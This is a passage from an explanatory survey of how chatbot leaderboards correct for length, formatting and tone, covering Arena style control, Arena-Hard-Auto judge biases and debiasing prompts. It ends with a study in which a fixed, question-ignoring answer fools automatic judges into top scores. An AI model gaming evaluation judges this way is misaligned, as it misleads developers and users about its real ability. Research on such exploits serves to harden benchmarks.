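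On AlpacaEval, the preference for length came from GPT-4, a judge the benchmark's maintainers could have replaced. Arena's votes came from people, and its maintainers kept those votes but changed the formula that turns them into scores.

### How style control works

The correction, which LMSYS named style control, adds four measurements to the Bradley-Terry model. One is the length of each answer in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The others are the numbers of headers, bold passages and list items. For an answer by model A and an answer by model B, the formula becomes

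P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ξ(A) − ξ(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

As before, ξ is a model's strength. Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature, and the matching γ is the effect of that difference on the vote. The maintainers jointly fit the strengths and the four γ values to the votes, then rank the models by ξ alone.

LMSYS measures each difference relative to the total:

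z = (feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B)

If one answer has 520 tokens and the other has 500, z for length is 20/1,020, or 0.02. If the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, z is 20/60, or 0.33. Both gaps are 20 tokens, but few readers would notice the first, while in the second pair one answer is twice as long as the other. AlpacaEval's formula would treat both pairs the same, because it divides the gap by the typical gap between the two models. LMSYS's last step is to rescale the four features so that their coefficients are comparable.

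Suppose A is stronger than B by 0.15, but B's answers are one unit longer on the rescaled measure. With a length coefficient of 0.25, close to the one LMSYS found, the sum is −0.10 and A wins 47.5% of the votes. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model would place A about 17 points below B, while style control would place it 26 points above.

The regression can separate the effect of length from a model's strength only because length varies from battle to battle. B sometimes writes less than its opponent, and the regression uses those battles to estimate how much its chances of winning fall. If each model's answers were always the same length, it would be impossible to tell from the votes whether a wordy model won because of its length or its content.

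Arena estimates a single length coefficient from the votes on all models, whereas AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate estimates one per model. Sharing the coefficient should make it harder to fake a length effect by cutting a model's losing answers short, because one model's battles barely change the estimate. But the maintainers have to assume that extra length helps every model equally, on every kind of request.

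### What changed in the ranking

Length had by far the largest coefficient. LMSYS also ran the regression with only some of the features.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual when rescaling, an answer one unit longer than an equally good rival gets 56% of the votes. A model whose answers were one unit longer in every battle would gain about 43 Arena points. A one-unit advantage in lists would add about five points.

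Leaving out length more than triples the list coefficient, because long answers tend to contain more lists. Leaving out formatting hardly changes the length coefficient.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both | Hard prompts: no control | Hard prompts: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
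| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 | 7 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 | 13 |

Grok-2-mini, a small model from Elon Musk's company xAI, fell furthest. In its summary, LMSYS lists Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, among those that rose substantially, but it stayed sixth overall and gained one place on hard prompts. Ranks also exaggerate the changes. Five models shared sixth place, so fairly small score changes could spread them over a dozen ranks.

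Formatting affected some ranks more than one would expect from its small coefficients. Claude 3 Opus rose to eighth when LMSYS controlled for formatting alone, but only to fourteenth when it controlled for length alone. This is partly because the formatting terms absorb some of the effect of length when length is not controlled for. Models may also differ more consistently in how they format answers than in how much they write.

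Style explains GPT-4o-mini's high rank better than it explains Claude 3.5 Sonnet's low one. In the hard prompts category, GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to eleventh with style control. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already second in that category before any correction, so its users' complaint was partly about the easier requests that make up the rest of the overall ranking.

### Enthusiasm and emoji

The maintainers extended the method to emotional tone on 22 April 2025 because recent models on the site seemed more emotionally expressive than earlier ones (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*). Two weeks earlier, LMArena had stated that an experimental Llama 4 model on the site was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

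To control for sentiment, Chen and colleagues counted the emoji in each answer and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sort the chatbot's tone into five classes. They told Gemini to ignore the user's messages and the subject of the conversation, so that a friendly answer about a sad topic would still count as positive. They then added the emoji count and the tone classes to the regression.

| Feature | With length and formatting | Without them |
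|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Positive | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Neutral | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Emoji count | −0.004 | −0.005 |

Voters favoured enthusiasm, but length had a much larger effect, with a coefficient of 0.238. Emoji had almost no effect of their own. The effect of a positive tone shrank once the regression included length and formatting, which suggests that cheerful answers tend to be longer or more heavily formatted.

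With all these features in the regression, Grok 3 and the experimental Llama 4 model dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a more neutral tone, rose.

Chen and colleagues also found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These figures overstate the effect of a positive tone because they don't account for which model wrote the answer or how long it was. A 64% win rate corresponds to 0.56 on the Bradley-Terry scale, while the coefficients for very positive and neutral answers differ by only 0.054. The units aren't exactly the same, but the gap is large enough that much of the advantage probably came from models that wrote very positive answers being better or writing longer ones.

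Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to requests such as "Roast me", where the user wants the chatbot to be rude. A correction that treated every harsh answer as worse would get these cases wrong.

### How the corrected ranking became the default

Style control was at first one of several optional views of the leaderboard. In a November 2024 Latent Space interview, *In the Arena*, the host said he had expected it to become the default, since length seemed the most obvious thing to control for. Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, two of the project's leaders, were still considering it but worried that choosing a default meant "introducing your opinion". They asked why their opinion should be the one that counted and suggested a poll.

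Style control became the default within the next nine months. On 26 August 2025, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced that the ranking of models with web search would return to "ordinary Bradley-Terry" by default, because style affected votes on search answers differently. This implies that style control was by then the default elsewhere. The switch probably happened before July 2025. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* says Arena has logged changes to its method since that month, and the log has no entry for the switch.

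The choice of default still changed the order at the top. Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard* (2025), a copy of the Arena table from 12 June, lists ranks with and without style control. One xAI model was tied for third without it and eighth with it.

In late 2026 Arena's main text ranking still uses style control. LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmark results, labels the Arena table of 28 October 2026 "style control, default view". Arena also publishes the uncorrected rankings for text, vision, search and documents. Its published data include no ranking that controls for sentiment. Scale AI, a data company, runs a competing leaderboard based on human votes, and its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) includes style control in the leaderboard's method.

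Arena's maintainers have since added regression terms for influences other than style. In March 2026 they began turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into battles between two models, and in May they started counting those votes. They found that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and that models did better when a model from the same company had written the earlier replies in the chat. They added a term for each effect.

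A redesign of Chatbot Arena in May 2025 let visitors continue a conversation after voting, with two new models that were given the winning answer as context. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* showed that Google's Gemini models won less often in these later rounds than in the first. The drop was smaller when the previous winning answer had also come from a Gemini model. About 30% of votes came from later rounds, enough to affect the scores of several models.

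### Whether style should count

Whether Arena should correct for style depends on what a reader wants to learn from the score. Someone choosing a chatbot may want to know whose answers people like without any adjustment for style, since clear headings help make an answer pleasant to read. When LMSYS introduced the correction, it accepted that "it's not just what you say, but how you say it" that matters for preferences.

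For a researcher who reads the score as a sign of ability, the uncorrected score mixes style with reasoning and knowledge, which are harder to improve. Developers can train a model to add headings and friendly phrases without making it reason better or know more, and users who dislike a layout can ask for another.

In the interview, Angelopoulos and Chiang described voters' biases but declined to judge whether they were good or bad. They offered style control to people who wanted to see how models would compare at equal length, and said the same method could adjust for a model's cost or size. Someone in the conversation objected that having no opinion is also an opinion, which seems right, because most readers look only at the default table.

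A model determines the length of its answer, and the length influences the vote. Holding length fixed therefore removes one way a model earns votes, and some of those votes may be deserved. LMSYS calls style a confounder, which is an outside factor that influences both a supposed cause and its effect, but length can't influence which model a voter sees because Arena picks the models for a battle without looking at their answers.

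LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where a model that writes out its steps produces a longer answer and is also more likely to be right. If voters prefer the answer because it is correct, the regression attributes part of that preference to length, and style control then removes that part from the model's score. Hu and colleagues raised a similar objection to AlpacaEval's length control.

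For this reason, LMSYS called its analysis "still observational" and said it hoped to run randomized trials in which it would deliberately vary length and formatting. Eight months later, Chen and colleagues gave the same caveat about tone, because answers with a positive tone might also be better answers.

### Raters and deliberately flawed answers

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) had already varied length and accuracy separately. Wu and Aji took 40 general questions from the set LMSYS had used to test Vicuna and had GPT-4 write twelve answers to each, six of about 100 words and six of about 50. At each length, one answer was correct, three contained factual errors of increasing severity, and two were correct but imitated the spelling or grammar mistakes of someone learning English. One answer with major errors advised people under stress to drink ten cups of coffee a day and to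 practise "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga. Wu and Aji checked the answers by hand and edited those that did not fit the intended version.

Wu and Aji paid 377 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to make 5,280 pairwise comparisons of the versions. Twenty experts with master's degrees from English-speaking countries judged 200 of these, and GPT-4 and Claude-1 also acted as judges. The ratings below use the Elo scale, with each version treated as a separate model.

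| Version | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Major errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Major errors, 50 words | 937 | 832 | 710 | 782 |
| Correct with grammar mistakes, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

Crowd workers rated a correct answer 121 points lower when it was cut to half its length, but only 66 points lower when it contained several major errors. They therefore rated the long answers with major errors 55 points above the short correct ones, equivalent to 58% of the votes. Experts preferred the short correct answers by 137 points. Both judge models also detected the false claims, but they rated a correct answer with bad grammar below a fluent one with major errors.

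Voters may reasonably prefer 100 correct words to 50, but preferring a long answer full of mistakes to a short correct one is much harder to defend. Regressions on Arena votes can't separate these two preferences, because nobody has marked which answers contain mistakes.

Wu and Aji's workers were probably less careful than Arena's voters. They judged answers to questions they had not asked, and their agreement with the experts was 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Arena visitors write their own requests, and graduate students who rechecked a set of votes for Chiang and colleagues agreed with most of those votes. The experiment shows that people who don't check facts can value length above accuracy, but it doesn't measure how often that happens on Arena.

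Wu and Aji proposed a different remedy from style control, which was to ask raters to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. This made GPT-4 noticeably better at penalizing factual errors, but the crowd workers showed no significant improvement. A separate question about accuracy helps only if the rater can check the answer and takes the time to do so.

### Formatting among evenly matched models

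Liu (2026) tested how well style alone could predict Arena votes, using a public set of 140,000 battles that LMArena had collected between April and July 2025. Liu measured eleven features of each answer, including word count, number of paragraphs and reading difficulty, and trained a regression to predict the winner from these features alone. Across the 98,000 usable votes, the regression reached an AUC of 0.656, meaning it scored a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

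Word count was the strongest predictor, but this regression did not control for which model wrote each answer. If better models also write more, some of their quality shows up as an effect of length. Liu therefore separately analyzed battles between models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other. The word-count coefficient fell from 0.58 to 0.14, which suggests that much of the original effect came from stronger models writing longer answers. Paragraphs and bullet points became relatively more important.

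In these close battles, style predicted the winner with an AUC of 0.585, compared with 0.53 for the models' overall win rates. Liu concluded that the top of the leaderboard has become "a beauty pageant" and that formatting decides the winner when models are evenly matched.

The numbers support a weaker claim. Liu selected battles between models with nearly equal win rates, so win rates could hardly predict the result, and style was bound to look predictive by comparison. Two equally strong models also don't answer every request equally well. The better-organized answer may also be more carefully thought out, and a regression that doesn't account for content can't separate the two effects. An AUC of 0.585 is not far above chance, so style did not decide most of these battles.

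Small effects can still matter on a leaderboard, because the advantage from a consistent formatting habit doesn't average out over thousands of votes. Liu also included a flattery score, which did not predict wins (p = 0.72), but it relied on surface features of the text and may have missed subtler sycophancy.

### One ranking for many users

Style control estimates the average voter's taste, but some voters may want short, plain answers while others want long ones. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) examined how well the overall ranking represents individual users. It used a public set of Arena votes cast by 13,383 users in 2023, and ranked the models separately for each of the 115 users who had voted at least 25 times.

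Gârbacea and colleagues compared individual users' rankings of models with the overall ranking. With Elo ratings, the average rank correlation was 0.43, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With Bradley-Terry, the average was only 0.04, and the correlation was below 0.1 for 57% of users. The researchers conclude that a single leaderboard is "actively misleading" for choosing a model.

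That conclusion goes further than the data allow, because a few dozen votes are too few to rank twenty models. The average user in the study had submitted 59 different requests. At one vote per request, they would have seen each model about six times. A model that truly wins 60% of its battles has an 18% chance of losing at least four out of six. Even if all 115 users had the same taste, their individual rankings would differ a great deal from one another and from the overall ranking. Gârbacea and colleagues test whether the correlations differ from zero, but it would be more useful to compare them with the correlations for simulated users who all share the average taste.

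The difference between the two methods' results also suggests noise. Both used the same votes, so if people's preferences had no relation to the overall ranking, the Elo correlation should have been close to zero too. Elo starts every model at the same rating and changes it in limited steps, so a few lucky wins have little effect. Bradley-Terry has no such limit, and a model that wins all of its few battles can receive an extremely high strength estimate. Gârbacea and colleagues interpret the lower Bradley-Terry correlation as greater sensitivity to individual taste, but greater sensitivity to chance would also lower it.

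Their second experiment offers somewhat better evidence that tastes differ. They trained a program to predict each user's ratings of the models from the topics and writing style of that user's requests. Compared with predicting the average rating for everyone, this reduced the error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley-Terry. The true improvement is probably smaller, because the test covered only 18 users and the researchers chose the program's design by its results on those same users.

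Gârbacea and colleagues suggest publishing separate rankings for different types of users, such as people who ask technical questions in formal language. Arena already divides its votes by type of request. In November 2025 it added rankings for eight occupational fields, including medicine and law, and one for expert-level requests, which make up 5.5% of the total. The medical ranking, for example, compares models on doctors' questions, but it still averages over doctors who prefer answers of different lengths.

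## Arena-Hard-Auto and judges that prefer style to substance

In April 2024, the Chatbot Arena team released Arena-Hard-Auto, an automatic stand-in for Arena. It takes its prompts from Arena's visitors but replaces the voters with a language model as judge, so testing a model costs about $20. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang et al., 2024) explains that simple prompts often fail to distinguish between good models. MT-Bench, the team's earlier test, had this problem, which made it too coarse for a developer choosing between two versions of the same model.

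### Finding 500 hard prompts

Li and colleagues started with 200,000 Arena prompts and removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English prompts. A program sorted the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then gave each prompt one point for each of these seven qualities it had: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and practical use. The team discarded prompts with fewer than six points and topics that averaged fewer than five. Game development and mathematical proofs scored high, and "Flirty Texting Strategies" scored low. The team drew 250 of the roughly 500 remaining topics at random and took two prompts from each.

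For every prompt, the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compares the model's answer with a baseline answer from the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The judge first writes its own answer, then chooses one of five verdicts, from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better". It judges each pair in both orders, which gives 1,000 verdicts per model. A Bradley-Terry fit turns these into a win rate against the baseline.

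Li and colleagues measured how well each benchmark distinguishes models by resampling its verdicts many times and computing a margin of error for each score. They defined separability as the share of model pairs whose margins do not overlap. Across the 190 pairs formed by twenty models, Arena-Hard-Auto separated 87.4%, AlpacaEval with length control 83.2%, and MT-Bench 22.6%. MT-Bench's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena was still 0.90, close to Arena-Hard-Auto's 0.93.

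The choice of prompts also affected how closely model rankings matched those of Arena's voters. Li and colleagues applied the same filter to WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Rankings on the filtered prompts had a correlation of 0.92 with the voters' rankings, compared with 0.46 on 250 random WildChat prompts.

Separability measures precision, and a biased judge can be very precise. Resampling the verdicts shows how much a score depends on chance, but it doesn't correct the judge's bias. A judge that always preferred bulleted lists would separate models that use them from models that don't with high statistical confidence.

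### Judge scores compared with answer keys

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, tested whether models that the judge scored higher also knew more, followed instructions better or behaved more safely. For the comparison, Feuer and colleagues built SOS-Bench ("Substance Outweighs Style") from 19 existing tests with answer keys.

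Of the 152,380 questions, about 22,600 test knowledge and reasoning, including graduate-level science and competition mathematics. Only 740 test whether a model follows instructions. The other roughly 129,000 test safety, for example whether a model relies on social stereotypes, refuses harmful requests or mistakenly refuses harmless ones.

Feuer and colleagues use these groups as measures of honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness, three aims that Anthropic popularized. The groups are only rough measures, especially of honesty. They point out that a model can't answer truthfully without the relevant knowledge, but a model that has the knowledge can still give misleading answers.

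They first compared the rankings of eight leading models on four public benchmarks. LiveBench and HELM are collections of tests with answer keys.

| Benchmarks compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard-Auto and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard-Auto | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard-Auto | 0.40 |

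The preferences of Arena-Hard-Auto's judge correlated less with answer-key scores than those of Arena's voters did. But with only eight models, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 to differ from zero at the usual significance threshold. The table therefore shows a weak or uncertain link, which does not fully support the paper's summary that judge preferences "do not correlate" with concrete measures.

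The training experiments are stronger evidence. Feuer and colleagues took three versions of Llama 3 8B, each trained on a different set of example conversations, and trained them further on preferences with DPO.

| Example conversations | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard-Auto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 to 24.5 | 43.8 to 44.5 | 50.6 to 51.0 | 4.3 to 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 to 21.8 | 36.6 to 38.5 | 43.9 to 48.9 | 18.0 to 40.8 |
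| UltraChat | 23.2 to 21.4 | 41.4 to 39.4 | 47.9 to 48.5 | 9.2 to 13.8 |

Preference training raised the judge's score by at least half every time, while knowledge scores fell by one to two points. The changes in instruction following were smaller than the margin of error, which is about 3.5 points because the test has so few questions. The Magpie model became noticeably safer, so the training brought some real gains. But even before that training, the judge scored the Magpie model highest of the three, although it was the worst at following instructions and the least safe.

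Feuer and colleagues also applied five preference-training methods to the UltraChat model. The three methods with the highest judge scores had the three lowest scores for both knowledge and instruction following. The method with the highest Arena-Hard-Auto score lost the most knowledge.

In the earlier training stage, where a model learns from example conversations, all three SOS-Bench measures rose with the amount of data, and Arena-Hard-Auto was the only measure that did not.

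### How judges applied their instructions

To find out what the judge rewarded, Feuer and colleagues replaced its usual prompt with one that listed five criteria: correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. They defined each criterion but did not rank them by importance, and they instructed the judge not to favour longer answers. The judge compared the two answers on each criterion, then gave an overall verdict. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each served as the judge in turn.

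| Criterion | Average correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges give style and completeness far more weight than the other criteria. The figures are consistent with this but don't prove it, because a judge that rates an answer highly overall may also give it a higher style score. The prompt defined good style as varied, conversational writing without long lists or generic introductions. Yet the tuned Llama model that the judge ranked above GPT-4 wrote what Feuer and colleagues call "verbose, didactic, blandly polite responses". The style score may therefore reflect the judge's overall assessment of an answer more than the prompt's definition of style.

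In a second experiment, Feuer and colleagues directly altered all of the highest-scoring Llama model's answers in one of four ways and used GPT-4o mini as the judge.

| Change to the answers | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

One answer explained how to build a chatbot that reads spreadsheets and PDF files. The researchers made an incorrect version that advised formatting the data inconsistently instead of consistently. The sarcastic version kept the correct advice but opened with "Oh, what a groundbreaking revelation!"

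The judge clearly tolerated errors, but the percentages exaggerate the contrast between accuracy and tone, because adding an error changed one statement in a long answer while adding sarcasm changed almost every sentence. GPT-4o mini is also a small model and may have missed some of the errors. A fairer test would include errors of different severity, as Wu and Aji's did.

Some attempts to fool the judge failed. Feuer and colleagues tried to make a model's answers look authoritative by adding genuine references, but the score fell by almost half. The judge, GPT-4o mini, often labeled the citations unnecessary.

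They also replaced the hard prompts with questions from non-technical Reddit forums such as AskHistorians, and the ranking hardly changed. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' poor results with random prompts. One possible explanation is that questions to historians are still demanding, whereas random chatbot prompts include many that any model can answer. If so, prompts need to be hard enough to separate models, but the judge applies much the same criteria whatever the subject. Changing the judge's instructions or the baseline model changed the ranking more. Having the judge write its own answer first made little difference.

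### Style control on Arena-Hard-Auto

Feuer and colleagues tested the benchmark's standard score. By November 2024, the maintainers had added an optional score that uses Chatbot Arena's style control. The project's documentation, LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, lists rankings under both scores as of 14 November.

| Model | Average length (tokens) | Standard score | With style control | Change in rank |
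|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 1,399 | 92.0 | 79.3 | 1st to 4th |
| o1-preview | 1,193 | 90.4 | 81.7 | 2nd to 3rd |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 691 | 85.2 | 86.4 | 3rd to 1st |
| Athene-V2-Chat | 884 | 85.0 | 72.1 | 4th to 7th |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B | 869 | 84.9 | 71.0 | 5th to 9th |
| Yi-Lightning | 875 | 81.5 | 66.9 | 7th to 13th |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | 567 | 79.3 | 82.2 | 8th to 2nd |
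| Claude 3 Opus | 541 | 60.4 | 65.5 | 21st to 14th |

As on Chatbot Arena, Anthropic's models rose in the ranking and models with long answers fell. It is hard to say whether the new ranking is better at the top, because the two o1 models were built to reason through difficult problems. The prompts were chosen for difficulty, and some of the models' extra length may have been useful steps in solving them.

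Overall, the corrected ranking matched human votes better. Li and colleagues compared it with Arena votes on hard English prompts, also with style control, and the rank correlation rose from 0.95 to 0.99. The 98.6% figure in the paper's summary comes from this comparison of two corrected rankings, not from comparing Arena-Hard-Auto's standard score with ordinary votes.

They also tried to game the score by giving Llama 3.1 70B different instructions about style.

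| Instruction | Standard score | With style control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| Answer in more detail | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Use more formatting | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| Use no formatting | 37.5 | 39.9 |
| Be chatty | 44.3 | 39.5 |

Style control removed the nine-point gain from asking the model for detail. Li and colleagues conclude that length and formatting can't be used to game the corrected score, but they tested too few instructions to support that claim. The correction also overshot, because asking the model for more formatting lowered its score by nearly seven points. It adjusts only for length and formatting, so it would not remove a judge's preference for a polite tone.

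### A second version with new judges

The maintainers released version 2 in the spring of 2025. It has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, and it requires GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges, according to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, a summary of the project's code page. The new baseline appears to be OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, because it has exactly 50, the score any model gets against itself, in Wizwand's *Chatbot Evaluation on ArenaHard v2*, a list of published results.

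o1-mini had already reached 92% against the old baseline, so a stronger one gives the top models more room to improve their scores. Old and new scores can't be compared, however, because the baselines differ. In Wizwand's list for September 2025, DeepSeek R1 has 57.4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet has 54.2. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, rose from 44.0 to 55.6 after further training, passing Claude. As with the 9-billion-parameter model on AlpacaEval, part of that gain may come from matching the judge's preferences more closely.

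Some users may still get the original benchmark without either correction. The documentation for EvalScope, a toolkit for testing models, describes the 2024 prompts, judge and baseline, and notes that the toolkit doesn't support style control.

LMArena has also given mixed guidance on what the score predicts. Its documentation recommended Arena-Hard-Auto for estimating how a model might perform on Chatbot Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* later used it for that purpose and reported a 112% gain from training on Arena data. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that a fixed test with a model as judge is "not representative of Chatbot Arena".

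### Prompts that help one judge and hurt another

Another way to correct a benchmark is to improve the judge's verdicts. Soumik tested prompts meant to do this on five judges in mid-2025 and published the results in April 2026. The judges had different biases. Soumik had a model pad 50 short answers to almost three times their length without adding facts. Llama 3.3 70B and both Gemini 2.5 models tended to prefer the padded version. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the original, but with only 50 pairs, that could be due to chance. When the longer answer was more complete, all five judges chose it at least 88% of the time.

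Most of the judges preferred headings and bullet points more strongly than people did. Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 pairs of answers with the same content and chose the formatted version 57% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 97% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 83% and GPT-4o 53%. Two people are a very small sample, but that can't explain a gap as large as Gemini's. The preference was strongest on mathematics and factual questions and weakest on creative writing, so it may partly reflect a real benefit of structure in technical answers.

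In the most elaborate correction, the judge scored five criteria and reasoned step by step, then repeated the comparison with the answers swapped. Soumik recorded a tie if the verdicts differed. The table compares this method with a plain prompt on 400 human-labeled MT-Bench pairs and about 200 pairs from LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially attractive. The last column shows how much more often the judge chose the padded answer than the short one, on a scale from −1 to 1.

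| Judge | Agreement on MT-Bench (%) | Agreement on LLMBar (%) | Preference for padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 to 65.5 | 83.5 to 76.5 | 0.40 to 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 to 71.0 | 80.0 to 81.0 | 0.24 to 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 to 69.5 | 74.0 to 78.0 | −0.12 to 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 to 65.7 | 73.4 to 65.3 | −0.04 to 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 to 69.5 | 66.5 to 53.5 | 0.44 to 0.56 |

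The correction helped Claude on both tests, did not help GPT-4o on MT-Bench and made Llama much worse on LLMBar. Ties explain much of the difference between the tests. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs a tie, so a judge that declares more ties can agree with them more often there, whereas a tie is always wrong on LLMBar.

Four of the five judges became more inclined to choose padded answers, even the three whose agreement with people on MT-Bench rose most. Asking only for step-by-step reasoning was safer. It never lowered LLMBar accuracy, and it raised Claude's to 87%. It also weakened Claude's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's preferences for formatting, though both preferences remained strong.

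### Warning a judge about its own bias

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) tested two ways of naming a bias directly to the judge, using Claude Opus 4.6 and two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B. One method warned the judge about the bias before it chose. The other let it choose, asked it to critique its verdict for that bias, and then had it decide again. The study compared both methods with an external critic, a small model that other researchers had trained to detect four kinds of bias.

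They tested seven biases, most of them with 500 questions that had known answers. For three new tests, a model made the wrong answers more attractive by adding invented citations, confident phrasing or professional formatting, and rewrote the right answers to be less attractive. The table shows how often the judge chose the right answer or, for order bias, how often its verdict stayed the same when the answers were swapped.

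| Bias | Judge | Plain prompt (%) | Warning (%) | Self-critique (%) | External critic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citations | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8 | 90.6 | 84.4 | 81.2 |
| Invented citations | gpt-oss-120b | 71.2 | 82.8 | 82.4 | 77.6 |
| Invented citations | Gemma 4 26B | 51.0 | 74.8 | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| Length | Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0 | 95.2 | 98.6 | 97.8 |
| Length | gpt-oss-120b | 95.0 | 94.4 | 95.8 | 97.2 |
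| Length | Gemma 4 26B | 76.4 | 75.4 | 91.6 | 89.4 |
| Order | Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.4 | 85.6 | 91.8 | 82.0 |
| Order | gpt-oss-120b | 80.0 | 83.9 | 78.2 | 76.2 |
| Order | Gemma 4 26B | 83.7 | 86.4 | 87.8 | 60.4 |

Self-critique improved results for 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias. Warnings improved results for 13 and slightly worsened them for seven, including all three judges on the formatting test. The external critic lowered accuracy in five of the nine cases with a new bias. It also made every judge less consistent when the order of the answers was swapped, although its training had covered position bias.

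Self-critique worked well except on invented citations. Claude Opus 4.6 initially got 106 questions with invented citations wrong. Self-critique corrected 28 of them, and a warning corrected 62. In its critique, the judge often identified the citation as fake and the claim as false, but still labeled its verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

Both methods work best when someone already knows which bias to look for. When Yin and colleagues asked Claude to check for "any systematic bias", accuracy on length rose by only 0.8 points, compared with 4.6 when the prompt named the bias, although they call the general prompt nearly as effective. Giving Claude a list of all seven biases recovered most of the difference, but such a list can't cover biases that nobody has thought to include.

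### What a stronger judge can fix

A stronger judge helps most when it can check the answer. On the formatting test, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the plain correct answer over the polished wrong one 97.6% of the time, even without a warning. Soumik found that several judges strongly prefer formatted answers, but the answers in each of those pairs had the same content, so the two results are compatible. A judge can reject a well-formatted mistake and still prefer the better-formatted of two equally good answers. Close rivals on a leaderboard often produce equally good answers, and Yin and colleagues did not test such pairs.

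Among Soumik's five judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the strongest bias toward formatting and the older GPT-4o had the weakest. General ability did not predict the strength of this bias. Both Gemini 2.5 models were more biased than the other three judges, and version 2 of Arena-Hard-Auto uses Gemini 2.5 as a judge. Gemini 2.5's verdicts may be more accurate on difficult prompts than those of the 2024 judge, but the benchmark's score still needs style control.

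## Constant answers that beat automatic judges

Length and style control adjust a judge's verdicts, so they help only if the judge has compared the right two answers. In October 2024, Zheng and colleagues at Sea AI Lab in Singapore (a different Zheng from the one behind MT-Bench) showed how to make a judge compare the wrong text. They wrote a constant-answer model, a program that ignores the question and always returns the same text, which human voters would never choose. They ran it on AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard-Auto and MT-Bench, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

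| Entry | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval, raw (%) | Arena-Hard-Auto | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best verified genuine entry | 57.5 | 51.3 | 82.6 | 8.96 |
| Best community entry | 78.5 | 77.6 | – | – |
| Constant answer, written by hand | 76.8 | 59.5 | 67.2 | 7.75 |
| Constant answer, after automated tuning | 86.5 | 76.9 | 83.0 | 9.55 |

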